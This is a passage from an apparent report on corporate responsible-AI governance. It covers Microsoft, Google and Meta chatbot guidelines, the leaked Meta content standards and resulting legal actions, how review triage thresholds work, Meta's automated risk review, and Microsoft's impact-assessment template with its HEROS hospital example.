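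Methods for measuring psychosocial risks are also unsettled. Microsoft has added benchmarks on AI companionship to its internal testing platform and is working with academics, civil society groups and other companies on shared tests for these risks. It has also released ASSERT, a tool that turns a written description of how a system should behave into automated tests. But Microsoft researchers have found significant problems with the common practice of using one AI system to judge another's output. A good score for avoiding emotional entanglement would therefore be weak evidence until people had checked what the test measures.

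Microsoft has been much blunter with customers who build on its models. A 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* banned erotic or romantic chatbots, chatbots "used for companionship purposes", and chatbots that imitated specific people without their explicit consent. A flat ban makes some sense, because Microsoft can redesign its own chatbot but has much less control over a customer's. The ban is easy to apply to a product called AI Girlfriend, but harder to apply to a homework helper that a lonely student has started talking to at night, because the developer didn't plan for it to be used for companionship.

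### Advice for designers

Guidelines like these set out what a team must achieve, and designers then have to decide what appears on the screen. Microsoft's page on types of AI harm, part of the advice for its Fluent design system, lists six categories: inaccurate, incomplete, biased, unsafe and non-transparent output, and overreliance (trusting output without checking it). These are five faults in the output and one user behavior, rather than harms.

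The page is best when it is specific. For example, it advises designers to ask what type of issue the user wants to report and offer choices such as "Incomplete output" and "Questionable sources", rather than show a feedback box that says only "Give us your feedback". It also advises them to tell users that their feedback will include the prompt and the response. Designers could apply this advice quickly, and the answers would be easier to sort.

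Most of the page is advice, but part of it works as a rule. When Microsoft scores designs against its responsible-AI principles, a design that scores 0 or 1 on preventing overreliance fails, however well it scores elsewhere.

Some of the advice is too general for health, such as the guideline that designers should always display an approved disclaimer asking users to check AI-generated content for accuracy. A traveller with a sore calf could confirm that the AI's advice about resting it was true, and still stay at home with a blood clot because the answer didn't mention that possibility.

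Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a public handbook for people who design AI products, is broader. Its chapters cover topics such as what users expect from a system, how much to explain and how to recover from errors. It gives teams exercises rather than requirements, so reading it closely does not ensure a good product.

Designers' advice and policies work best together. A policy might require boundaries against emotional entanglement, but a designer decides how the chatbot responds when a user says goodnight. A single reply saying that it gets lonely without the user would violate the policy.

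### Rules, principles and paired examples

Guidelines can take the form of rules, principles or examples. Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which Reuters made public in August 2025, barred definitive health, legal or financial advice in language such as "I recommend". Rules like this make reviews consistent, because two people checking the same conversation will usually agree on whether the phrase appears. They fail when a product follows their wording but not their purpose. "Most people with a sore calf just rest it" contains no recommendation, but it would keep the traveller at home just as well as a recommendation would.

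A principle such as "help users avoid emotional entanglement" covers phrases and situations that its writers did not anticipate, but reviewers may apply it differently. One may find a chatbot that remembers birthdays charming while another finds it manipulative, and neither can use the principle to persuade the other. A team under pressure to launch will probably favor the more lenient judgment.

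Paired examples place an acceptable output beside an unacceptable one. They help contractors who label thousands of outputs and have little time to think about principles, because they show what separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. Meta's standards paired images as well as text. For one sexualised request about a pop star, the acceptable image showed her holding an enormous fish.

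A reader can still learn the wrong lesson from a pair of example conversations. Someone who sees the two about calf pain might conclude that a health assistant should always ask about flights, and then approve a conversation about chest pain that never mentions the patient's heart.

Pairs of examples can also make a bad output look reasonable. A milder reply may seem fine beside an appalling one, even when the conversation should never have started, because a person comparing the two can easily forget to ask whether either belongs in the product.

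It is probably safest to attach every example to a rule and give a short reason for it. If an example conflicts with the rule, the rule should take precedence and the owner should be told. A third label for the preferred answer would also help. According to Meta's standards, acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so a contractor could tell which outputs to reject but not always which to aim for.

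### Meta's content risk standards

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. It set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

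*Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' republication of the Reuters report, describes how the standards permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. The standards also permitted comments on a child's attractiveness, with an example involving an eight-year-old, but they prohibited chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

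The standards also banned hate speech but made an exception that let the chatbot argue that one racial group was less intelligent than another. They allowed false statements, such as one about a living person's health, as long as the chatbot added that the statement was untrue. They permitted some violent images that did not show death or gore.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions in August 2025, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised content about children. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to release the updated document.

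Later that month, Meta began blocking chatbot conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance. Stephanie Otway, another spokesperson, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025). She went further than Stone, who had blamed particular examples.

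In September, Business Insider obtained Meta's revised guidelines for the contractors who train its chatbots. According to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025), the new rules barred any content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. They also prohibited giving minors advice about intimacy, and romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or if a user of any age asked the chatbot to play one. The guidelines still sorted content into acceptable and unacceptable, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*.

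These rules are much better, but most of them depend on knowing that the user is a minor, and children lie about their age. In October, Meta announced controls that depend more on parents, who would be able to turn off all their children's chats with AI characters or block particular characters (Fortune, 2025). Parents would also get "insights" into what their children discussed, but not the full conversations.

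### Legal consequences up to late 2026

A New Mexico court has since ordered Meta to restrict its chatbots. The state had sued in December 2023, well before the leak, mainly over the design of Facebook and Instagram and the sexual exploitation of children there. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), filed on 6 August, requires Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its AI chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

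The order overlaps heavily with Meta's revised guidelines, but a court can enforce it. Meta must file progress reports in the case every six months. The order also requires Meta to treat a user of its platforms as a minor when it believes the user is under 18 but cannot estimate an exact age, until the user proves otherwise.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid wrote that Meta had presented evidence that teenagers often evade its safety tools, yet had "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use chatbots as intended. He concluded that the company should expect malicious and mischievous use. A guideline writer could apply this by including worked examples in which a 14-year-old claims to be 25.

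The order applies only in New Mexico, and its five-year term pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta has said it will appeal, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (2026). PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the order also gives Meta no deadline for introducing the safeguards.

Most of the judgment concerns social media, so the $567 million, which goes into a fund for teenagers' mental health, is not entirely a penalty for the chatbot rules. The judgment's finding on chatbots cites an expert's testimony about how people can misuse them.

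The same caution applies to Meta's proposed settlement of up to $17 billion with 51 attorneys general, reached later in August. Its terms include daily time limits for users under 18, a block on night-time use and an independent auditor. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists no measures specific to chatbots.

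### How four kinds of approver could miss it

If lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist all approved the standards, there are several possible explanations for the passages on children. The approvers may have read them and agreed with them. Each approver may have read only the parts of a very long document that concerned their own work. Or someone may have added the examples after the approval. Stone's word "erroneous" would fit either of the last two explanations.

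The limit for children under 13 makes a simple mistake less likely, because somebody seems to have thought about where to draw the line and then drawn it in a terrible place. In a letter to Meta, US senator Edward Markey (2025) noted that the document repeatedly included examples of chatbots talking to children, even though the company supposedly kept children off its platforms. He also pointed out that Meta used the guidelines internally and changed them only after Reuters reported on them.

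A document signed by several reviewers can be less thoroughly checked than the signatures suggest. A lawyer may ask whether an output is legal, an engineer whether contractors can label it consistently, and a policy specialist whether the company can defend it. All of them could approve the document in good faith without anyone asking how the conversation would affect the child. Reviewers may also read less carefully when they know that three other departments will read the same pages.

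Experience with social media may have made this worse. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform allowing a user to post troubling material is different from the platform producing it. Meta had spent years deciding which posts to tolerate, and a standard that lists acceptable outputs without requiring them to be good is much like a standard for tolerating posts. It is only a guess that the drafters carried over this way of thinking, but it would help explain why trained people approved text that most parents would reject at once.

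A company could reduce the problem by making one person responsible for every example that involves a child, and by having a child-safety specialist read those examples separately. It could also record who read which pages, because an approval that covers pages 40 to 55 is worth more than one that vaguely covers all 200.

### What one leaked document cannot show

In his letter, Markey asked how Meta had produced, approved and used the standards, how it added examples, and whether its red teams (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) worked from the document. The published passages cover little of this. They show what contractors were allowed to accept, but not whether anyone trained a chatbot on those examples.

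We also cannot tell from the leak how often the chatbots behaved this way. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers. But a chatbot might do this because its guidelines allowed it or because the company failed to enforce a rule against it, and changing the guidelines would solve only the first problem.

The document also does not show that Meta's rules were worse than other companies'. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that he could understand why Meta kept it confidential but found this frustrating, because such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems are likely to behave. Microsoft's public summary of its Sensitive Interactions Policy is only a few sentences long and includes no sample replies. Outsiders can therefore examine the exact wording of Meta's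 withdrawn rules more easily than that of Microsoft's current ones.

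## Choosing which projects to review

A large company builds too many AI products for reviewers to question every team at length. Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year, or about ten every working day, and some of the products were presumably much less worrying than others. Companies therefore triage projects, sorting them by apparent risk to decide how much review each one gets.

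A mistake at this stage is hard to correct later. Reviewers may still find the problem of the unmentioned flight even if they ask a health chatbot's team poor questions, but not if they never hear about the chatbot.

### From registration to a specialist

The first step is to register the project. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's own IT projects, describes a mandatory internal tool that logs every project and guides the team from its first impact assessment to the final review.

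A register relies on teams to report their projects, and a team may not think of a change as a new project. Suppose the makers of the interview tool add a button that gives each candidate a score out of ten. This may seem like a small update to them, but recruiters could now rank candidates without reading even the summaries. Microsoft's 2022 standard, which the company has since rewritten, required teams to update their impact assessment at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new release stage. Reviewers also had to look at the first assessment before development started. The design is easy to change at that point, but the later updates matter because the team knows least then about what it will build.

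Next, the team fills in a short questionnaire. Microsoft uses "a small set of fact-based questions" that employees without specialist knowledge can answer, but its report does not list them. For the interview tool, useful questions might be whether the product records people who are not its customers, whether anyone will use its output to make decisions about a person's job, and whether it can act in other software without approval. A colleague could check these facts, as with the triggers for guidelines.

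Software then applies rules to the answers and gives the team a set of requirements. A tool that tidies spreadsheet formatting might get only the core requirements. The interview tool should get more, and should also go to a specialist because of the answer about jobs. Microsoft updated its routing rules over the past year and added quality control to ensure that each assessment suits the release. It doesn't explain who does the checking or how often they find a mistake.

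The last step is escalation, which Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* illustrates with a face-recognition case from an older version of the process. An employee submitted three proposed uses through a central intake tool. In such cases, a responsible-AI champion gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the team, assessed the possible effects on people and society, and looked for past cases to use as guidance. If there were none or the case needed more expertise, the champion took it to the Sensitive Uses Working Group, part of Aether, an internal AI ethics committee.

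Checking past cases saves time and helps similar teams get similar answers, but only if reviewers choose the right comparison. For example, a decision to allow face recognition for unlocking a laptop is little help in deciding whether to allow it at the front door of a school, where the children can't choose another way in.

### Restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses

A project at Microsoft needs a sensitive-use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of the following:

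- A consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- Significant physical or psychological injury. The example is a system that gives safety alerts in industrial workplaces.
- A restriction or violation of someone's human rights. The example is computer vision in public spaces, which could restrict the right to assemble.

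The safety alerts qualify for review even though their purpose is to prevent injuries, presumably because a worker who trusts the system could walk into danger when an alert fails to sound. A team therefore can't avoid review because its product is meant to help people. Nor can it avoid review by assuming that customers will use the product properly, since the test includes foreseeable misuse.

The interview tool should qualify under the first criterion, even if a recruiter makes the decision. The system in Microsoft's healthcare example also qualifies, though it only sets priorities and somebody else may still decide who gets treated.

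Words such as "consequential" and "significant" are open to interpretation, and Microsoft seems to apply the criteria broadly. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities, but Microsoft doesn't specify which criterion it met. It may have qualified because it could affect someone's job, since one of its safeguards is to refuse requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Copilot Health was reviewed because health information is sensitive, which also doesn't quite match the wording of any criterion.

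Microsoft's 2025 filing with the OECD defines three classes, one of which is sensitive uses. Teams must notify the Office of Responsible AI of sensitive uses and take additional governance steps.

Restricted uses are subject to specific limits, usually on developing or deploying the technology. The Office of Responsible AI defines these uses and updates the list periodically. The Deployer Chapter bans them outright, so a reviewer does not need to weigh their benefits.

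Unsupported uses are those that a team can foresee but did not design or test the system for, or that Microsoft advises customers to avoid. For the interview tool, using an old summary to decide on a promotion could be unsupported. These uses belong mostly in the impact assessment and the advice to customers. But customers can ignore that advice, so an unsupported use that could lead to people losing their jobs is also a reason to send the product for a sensitive-use review.

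Microsoft is also trying to match its criteria to the "high-risk" categories in new laws, which cover areas such as healthcare, law enforcement and biometric identification. The sensitive-use programme gives the company an early indication of which products those laws may cover. Matching the criteria lets a team answer one set of questions instead of two, but the company still needs its own criteria, because a product can cause serious psychological injury before any law classifies it as high-risk.

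### Google's launch reviews

Google's Launch Review forum handles models, while applications go through central expert reviews, their own launch forums, and "launch infrastructure". Google doesn't define this last term, but it presumably means the software teams use to register a launch and show that they have met the requirements.

Google gives more scrutiny to new model capabilities and to products for younger users. In its 2025 filing, the company described a Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind that reviews the first ethics and safety assessments of new capabilities and advises developers while they are still working. The council also reviews later test results, and its decisions inform releases. Google has extra tests and safeguards for any product it plans to open to users under 18.

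A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence. Its role is very different from the everyday work of sorting launches.

Google names more of the bodies involved than Microsoft does, but it gives less detail about when an application goes to them. An outsider can reasonably guess that Microsoft would treat the interview tool as a sensitive use. The same outsider would know that experts review Google's AI launches, but not how much time they would spend on this one.

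### Microsoft's review counts

Microsoft's sensitive-use team received more than 450 submissions from July 2025 to June 2026, the same period as those nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews. That is nearly a quarter of the more than 1,900 submissions it has received since 2019.

More than 30% of the 450 cases involved agents that operate a computer, other agentic products, or autonomy in office work. Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft says that 30% of the 2,500 generative AI releases were agentic. The two figures describe different groups, so both could be correct.

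Nearly 30% of the sensitive-use cases, or about 135, were custom systems for particular customers. Of these, nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% were in financial services. Custom work is a good candidate for review because an ordinary model can become much riskier depending on how a customer uses it. A text summariser is fairly harmless in a marketing department but could affect a patient's treatment if a hospital uses it on referral letters.

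Microsoft does not say that the 450 cases are a subset of its 2,500 generative AI projects, so dividing 450 by 2,500 to get 18% doesn't reliably give the share of those projects it sends to specialists. The sensitive-use criteria also cover systems that aren't generative, such as cameras that count people in a public square, so some of the 450 may not be among the 2,500.

Microsoft also publishes no error rates for its triage, so outsiders can't tell how many dangerous projects went past the reviewers.

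### What happens when the threshold moves

An example with invented numbers shows why the error rates matter. Suppose a company has 2,500 projects, of which 100 could cause serious harm. Its questionnaire flags 90 of those 100, along with 15% of the other 2,400, or 360 projects. Reviewers therefore get 450 cases, of which one in five is serious, and the questionnaire misses 10 serious projects.

The company can change how worrying a team's answers must be before the project goes to a reviewer. The table shows two alternative thresholds, again with invented rates.

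| Threshold | Serious projects flagged | Other projects flagged | Cases for reviewers | Share of cases that are serious | Serious projects unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75 | 120 (5%) | 195 | 38% | 25 |
| Middle | 90 | 360 (15%) | 450 | 20% | 10 |
| Low | 97 | 720 (30%) | 817 | 12% | 3 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 255 reviews and finds 15 more serious projects, or one for every 17 extra reviews. Lowering it from middle to low adds another 367 reviews and finds only seven more, or about one for every 52. The extra reviews may still be worthwhile if one of those seven projects is a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself.

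A low threshold can lead to fewer serious projects being caught if the company doesn't hire more reviewers. Suppose the reviewers have 4,500 hours a year, which allows ten hours per case at the middle threshold and about five and a half at the low one. If they recognise 90% of the serious problems in ten hours but only 80% in five and a half, they will catch 81 serious projects at the middle threshold and about 78 at the low one, even though the low threshold flags more of them. Reviewers who see seven harmless cases for every serious one may also start to expect the next case to be harmless.

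Better questions can reduce both kinds of error at once. For example, asking whether anyone will use the output in a hiring decision, rather than whether the product makes the decision, would flag the interview tool but still clear a tool that books meeting rooms.

To learn how often triage clears serious projects by mistake, a company has to review some of the projects it cleared. In the middle row of the table, 10 of the 2,050 cleared projects are serious. If reviewers checked 100 cleared projects at random, they would have about a 60% chance of finding none of the ten, and they might conclude that the questionnaire was working perfectly. They would need to check more than 500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A company can do better by sampling more heavily from projects that only just passed, although this won't help with a project whose team gave a wrong answer to an important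 question.

### Meta's move to automated review

Microsoft automates the routing of projects, and in 2025 Meta planned to automate much of the review as well. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Until then, people had carried out almost all of its privacy and integrity reviews. Integrity is Meta's term for problems such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Privacy reviews were also a legal matter, because Meta has been under an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission since 2012.

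Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team confirms that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but people still review some projects, such as those with new risks or whose teams want more feedback. According to the documents, the product team decides whether a project gets a human review.

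Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and auditing the automated decisions. But Allyn and Bond found that Meta was considering automation in areas including AI safety and risks to young people. These accounts could both be true, because some decisions in high-risk areas are low-risk, such as changing the colour of a button on a teenager's account. The dispute is about who distinguishes those decisions from riskier ones, such as letting strangers message the teenager.

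Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR. In *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he insisted that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people wrote the rules in advance, such as those on deleting data, and the system applied them. An issue went to a person if the automated review flagged it or the rules didn't cover it. However, Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and he listed youth protection and AI governance among the first areas for the new process.

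Sherman's distinction is fair for a rule such as deleting data within 30 days, which software can apply with little judgement. It is weaker when an AI system has to infer from a team's description which rules apply. If the system misclassifies a companionship chatbot as a customer service tool, it has in practice made a decision about risk, even if a person wrote every rule.

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which drew on a New York Times report. Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for Meta's products, did not give a number when he told staff about the cuts. He said technology could now handle routine processes, according to Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025).

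By March 2026, the system was doing more than checking a questionnaire. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that AI now did "a first pass" in most cases, while experts checked its accuracy and concentrated on new or high-impact problems. The AI filled in parts of the forms in advance and scanned product proposals and code for possible problems. Manual processes were to be "the fallback — not the default". This is close to what NPR had reported ten months earlier, although Protti doesn't give the share of reviews that Meta has automated.

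Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports that the company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If Meta did automate 90% of these reviews, people would review about 180 a month and software the other 1,620.

### The case for and against automation

Speed is the most obvious benefit of automation. According to Protti, experts at Meta often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could begin. Automated checks can also run while engineers are writing the code, when a problem is still easy to fix. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated effort and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI. She added that people still had to check the systems.

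Consistency may be the better argument for automated review. Two human reviewers can judge the same product differently because one is tired or has just dealt with a scandal. Meta has turned its policies into hundreds of reusable requirements, and software can check every product against all of them. It can also recheck products whenever one of the hundreds of data protection laws changes, which no team of people could do by hand.

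But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. If a rule wrongly treats a chatbot's memory as an ordinary storage feature, every chatbot with a memory will pass. A careless reviewer would miss only some of them, and a colleague might catch others.

The strongest objection is that teams are judging their own risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Teams evaluated this way have little reason to request a manual review that could delay a launch. Krieger had seen some self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He accepted some automation and thought Meta had room to streamline its reviews, but he expected quality to suffer if the company went too far.

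Other critics in the NPR report were anonymous, and one still worked on risk reviews, so they may have been defending their own jobs as well as the public. One former employee said that outsiders examine every new Meta product closely and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. That should worry even an executive who cares only about speed, because saving a week before launch doesn't help much if the company then spends a year dealing with a lawsuit.

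Having AI fill in the forms only partly solves this problem. The software has no stake in the launch, so it may report a feature that the team would rather not mention. But a busy manager may approve a completed form without reading it closely, and a mistake in the product description will then carry through to the requirements. It would be safer for the team to write short answers first, then use the software to find where the code or the proposal contradicts them.

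There is little public evidence on whether these benefits outweigh the dangers. Protti writes that automation has made reviews faster and more accurate, but he gives no figures for missed risks before or after the change, and no results from the audits that Meta mentioned in 2025.

New kinds of harm are the hardest for automated triage to catch, because nobody can write a rule for a problem nobody has thought of. Meta has senior experts make critical decisions about new products that its requirements don't cover, including some AI products, and then turns those decisions into requirements. This is sensible for products that are obviously new, but less likely to help when a familiar product causes a new harm. The homework helper that becomes a lonely student's companion might meet every requirement for homework helpers, so the software wouldn't refer it to an expert and the team would have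 no reason to.

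## Questioning a product team about possible harms

When a project reaches a reviewer after triage, someone still has to get the team talking about what could go wrong. Many development teams find it hard even to start, according to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024). For that paper, researchers worked with practitioners and compliance experts on a better form.

It helps to ask a product team questions in a set order. The team describes the system, lists what people might do with it, lists everyone it could affect, and considers how each group could gain or lose. The team then considers how the system could fail or be misused, and drafts mitigations. Each answer informs the next, so a team that leaves a patient's family off the list of affected people, for example, is unlikely to think of a harm to them.

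### Microsoft's template and guide

Microsoft has published a form for this work, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022). It has five sections: system information, intended uses, adverse impact, data requirements and a summary of impact. The *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) explains how to fill in the form and adds prompts, group exercises and a worked example. Microsoft advises teams to hold at least one session for each exercise and write the highlights into the form.

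Both documents accompany the 2022 version of the Responsible AI Standard, and it is unclear whether the 2026 rewrite has replaced them. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page still offered both, and Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* called the impact assessment the "main driving force" of the standard. But Microsoft's description of the new standard in its transparency report later that year mentions neither document, and neither does *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the Microsoft blog post that introduced the report.

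The form has most likely moved into the tool that Microsoft's IT engineers use to register projects. The engineers name the champion who should review the system, and before release they complete a much longer assessment of the data, possible harms and mitigations, which are largely the subjects of the 2022 form. The guide's rules for choosing mitigations are probably out of date, because they refer to numbered goals in the old standard, whereas the new one has core and scenario requirements.

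New Zealand officials also used Microsoft's form for GovGPT, a government chatbot, and released a copy of the template under the country's Official Information Act.

A company starting today could also use ISO/IEC 42005:2025, the international standard for assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. It offers guidance, so companies cannot be certified against it. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, allows certification and requires organisations to have a process for assessing impacts. Microsoft holds that certification for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, so it must still assess impacts, whether or not it still uses the 2022 form.

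### Describing the system and its uses

The guide's worked example is an imaginary system called HEROS (Hospital Employee and Resource Optimization System). It predicts how long each surgery patient will stay in hospital. Staff use the predictions to allocate beds, and administrators use them to schedule nurses. Its makers trained it on one hospital's records of patients' medical histories, operations and lengths of stay, along with past staffing.

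The team first describes the system in plain language, for a reader who understands AI but has never seen this product. It also explains who will use the system, how those people do the job today and why the system would be an improvement. A reviewer can learn a lot from a poor answer. For example, a team that cannot explain how nurses allocate beds now probably hasn't watched them do it.

Next, the team writes down the intended uses, giving a person, a purpose and a place for each. It is difficult to see how a feature such as "predicts length of stay" could hurt anyone, so the team describes a use that names the people involved, such as "Hospital staff allocate beds to surgery patients in the recovery wing".

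The team then lists other things people might do with the system, "no matter how outlandish they seem at first". The HEROS team thinks of three:

- An insurer could refuse to pay for days beyond the predicted stay.
- Staff could turn patients away because the system predicts a full ward.
- Staff could hack the system to change nurses' shifts.

The team classifies the hacking as misuse and the other two as unsupported uses, because it is not designing or testing for them. It also decides that all the uses, including the intended ones, are sensitive, and submits the system for review.

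A reviewer should keep asking questions even when a use is called "unsupported." The insurer is arguably the most worrying item on the list, and the reviewer should ask whether an insurer could get the prediction. If the hospital stores it in the patient's record and sends the record with the claim, the insurer will see it. The team could prevent this by keeping the prediction out of the record, which would work much better than asking insurers in the manual not to use it.

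### Listing everyone affected

Microsoft provides ten prompts for finding the people a system could affect. Six are for direct stakeholders, who interact with the system or are the subject of its predictions, and four are for people it affects indirectly. The table applies the prompts to bed allocation. The first four rows follow the guide, and the rest are suggestions.

| Prompt | People affected by HEROS |
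|---|---|
| End users | Nurses and administrative staff |
| People the system evaluates | Patients with scheduled surgery; patients with emergency surgery |
| Oversight and control | Hospital administrators and their developers |
| Owners or deployers | Hospital administrators |
| Builders | The product team |
| Malicious actors | An employee who wants to keep a bed free for a friend |
| Communities | People who live hours from any other hospital |
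| Associated parties | A daughter who misses work because her father comes home early |
| Bystanders | Visitors and patients elsewhere in the hospital |
| Regulators and civil society | Health authorities and patients' groups |

The team should try to find at least one stakeholder for every prompt, even if a prompt seems irrelevant. The purpose is to find people the team would otherwise forget, so it doesn't matter much which row someone ends up in. Microsoft's *Harms Modeling* also lets teams include places as stakeholders, such as historic buildings and sacred spaces.

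The team also has to decide how finely to divide people into groups. The HEROS team separates emergency patients from scheduled ones because staff are under more stress in an emergency, and because the predictions may be less accurate when patients arrive without a medical history, as some emergency patients do. It combines nurses and administrative staff into one group because both read the predictions and allocate beds. This seems less wise, since a nurse can see that a patient is too ill to go home, while an administrator may have only the prediction.

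The team leaves out past patients, reasoning that their data is anonymous and the finished system cannot affect them. A reviewer could challenge this, since a past patient may need another operation. Past patients' records also shape the predictions for later patients, which causes the most interesting harm in the example.

### Asking about benefits, harms and failures

For each group, the team starts with benefits. For example, a patient with a scheduled operation would have a better idea of how long they will be in hospital, and could arrange childcare or a house-sitter.

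Harms are harder to think of, so Microsoft supplies prompts based on its AI principles. One is about what could happen without proper human oversight. In response, the HEROS team considers automatic bed allocation, where an unchecked bad prediction could compromise a patient's recovery. Another is about what could happen if people lack the information to use the output properly. The team imagines staff misreading a prediction and giving a patient too little time in bed.

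Even the guide's worked example shows how easily a team can dismiss a harm. A note on the prompt about systems that work worse for some demographic groups says that this harm "does not apply to HEROS". Yet the team has already noticed that predictions may be less accurate for emergency patients without a medical history. Some of those patients have no history because they are poor or recent immigrants and rarely see a doctor. Later in the guide, the team considers the same category of harm for patients on low incomes.

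A reviewer should ask for a reason whenever a team writes "not applicable". Near the end of the template, a team that rules out one of the fairness goals must explain why, but in the earlier section on fairness it can enter "N/A" without explanation.

The team then considers predictable failures. If HEROS predicts too long a stay, a patient could remain in hospital unnecessarily and risk losing a job. If it predicts too short a stay, the patient could go home before recovering. A complete outage would matter most in an emergency. The predictions could also get gradually worse as the hospital changes how it treats patients.

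Microsoft suggests three ways to start this conversation: think like a hacker, consider what a non-expert might assume about the system, and imagine a very negative news story about it. Thinking like a hacker can include looking for ways to misuse a system without breaking into it. Another of the guide's examples involves software that blocks suspicious websites. Website owners could learn what triggers its warnings and then trigger them on competitors' sites, all while the software works as designed.

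The form also has five descriptions of the role people play, and the team ticks one. They range from people only dealing with alerts to a person approving every action before it happens. The HEROS team would probably tick the approval option and feel reassured, but the reviewer should ask how many beds a nurse has to approve in an hour. If the answer is 40, she is probably approving them while doing something else.

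### From one harm to one mitigation

The guide follows one harm through to a mitigation. The stakeholder is a low-income surgery patient. Low-income patients may have had short hospital stays because they could not afford longer ones. HEROS could learn this pattern, predict a short stay for a patient with severe health needs, and so reduce her access to a bed.

The team finds two matching goals in the 2022 standard, one about worse service for some groups and the other about unfair allocation of resources. It picks the second because HEROS is meant to allocate resources. It then writes a plan to evaluate the data and the system's performance for patients from low-income communities, and to reassess the design if it finds disparities in the predictions or in who gets resources.

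This is a reasonable start, but a team could follow part of the plan and miss the problem. Suppose patients need six days to recover from an operation, but poorer patients leave after four because of the cost. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict four days for a poor patient. She leaves after four days, so the prediction counts as accurate even though she needed six. If the team compares error rates for rich and poor patients, it will find nothing wrong.

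Comparing the predictions themselves would reveal the gap between four days and six. But the team would then have to decide whether the gap is a fault, and they would be tempted to reply that poorer patients really do leave sooner.

A much earlier question in the guide, about what the system's outputs are intended to represent, gets to the root of this. HEROS predicts how long patients stay, but a nurse allocating beds needs to know how long they should stay. A stronger mitigation would be to train the system on clinicians' judgements of when each patient was ready to leave. If the hospital has no such records, the team could at least ensure that a nurse examines each patient before she loses a bed because of a prediction.

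The form's question about geography also matters here, because a model trained on data from hospitals that charge patients by the day will learn different patterns from one trained on data from hospitals where care is free.

At this stage the mitigations are only first ideas. The team still has to judge how likely and how serious each harm is before anyone decides whether to release the product.

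### Improving a weak answer

In the guide, one member of the HEROS team suggests that patients are the end users. A colleague disagrees, because the prompt defines an end user as someone "directly involved in using or operating the system". The team agrees on nurses and administrative staff instead. A team that mistakes patients for users may also assume that patients can ignore a bad prediction or switch the system off.

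The other answers in this table are invented, but similar ones could come up in almost any review.

| Weak answer | Follow-up question | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Patients are the end users." | Who reads the prediction and acts on it? | Nurses and administrative staff. Patients have to live with the result. |
| "The prediction might be inaccurate." | If it is two days too short, where is the patient on the second night? | At home alone, unable to change her own dressing. |
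| "A nurse makes the final decision." | How does she overrule the system, and how often did that happen in the pilot? | She has to phone a manager, so nobody did it at night. |
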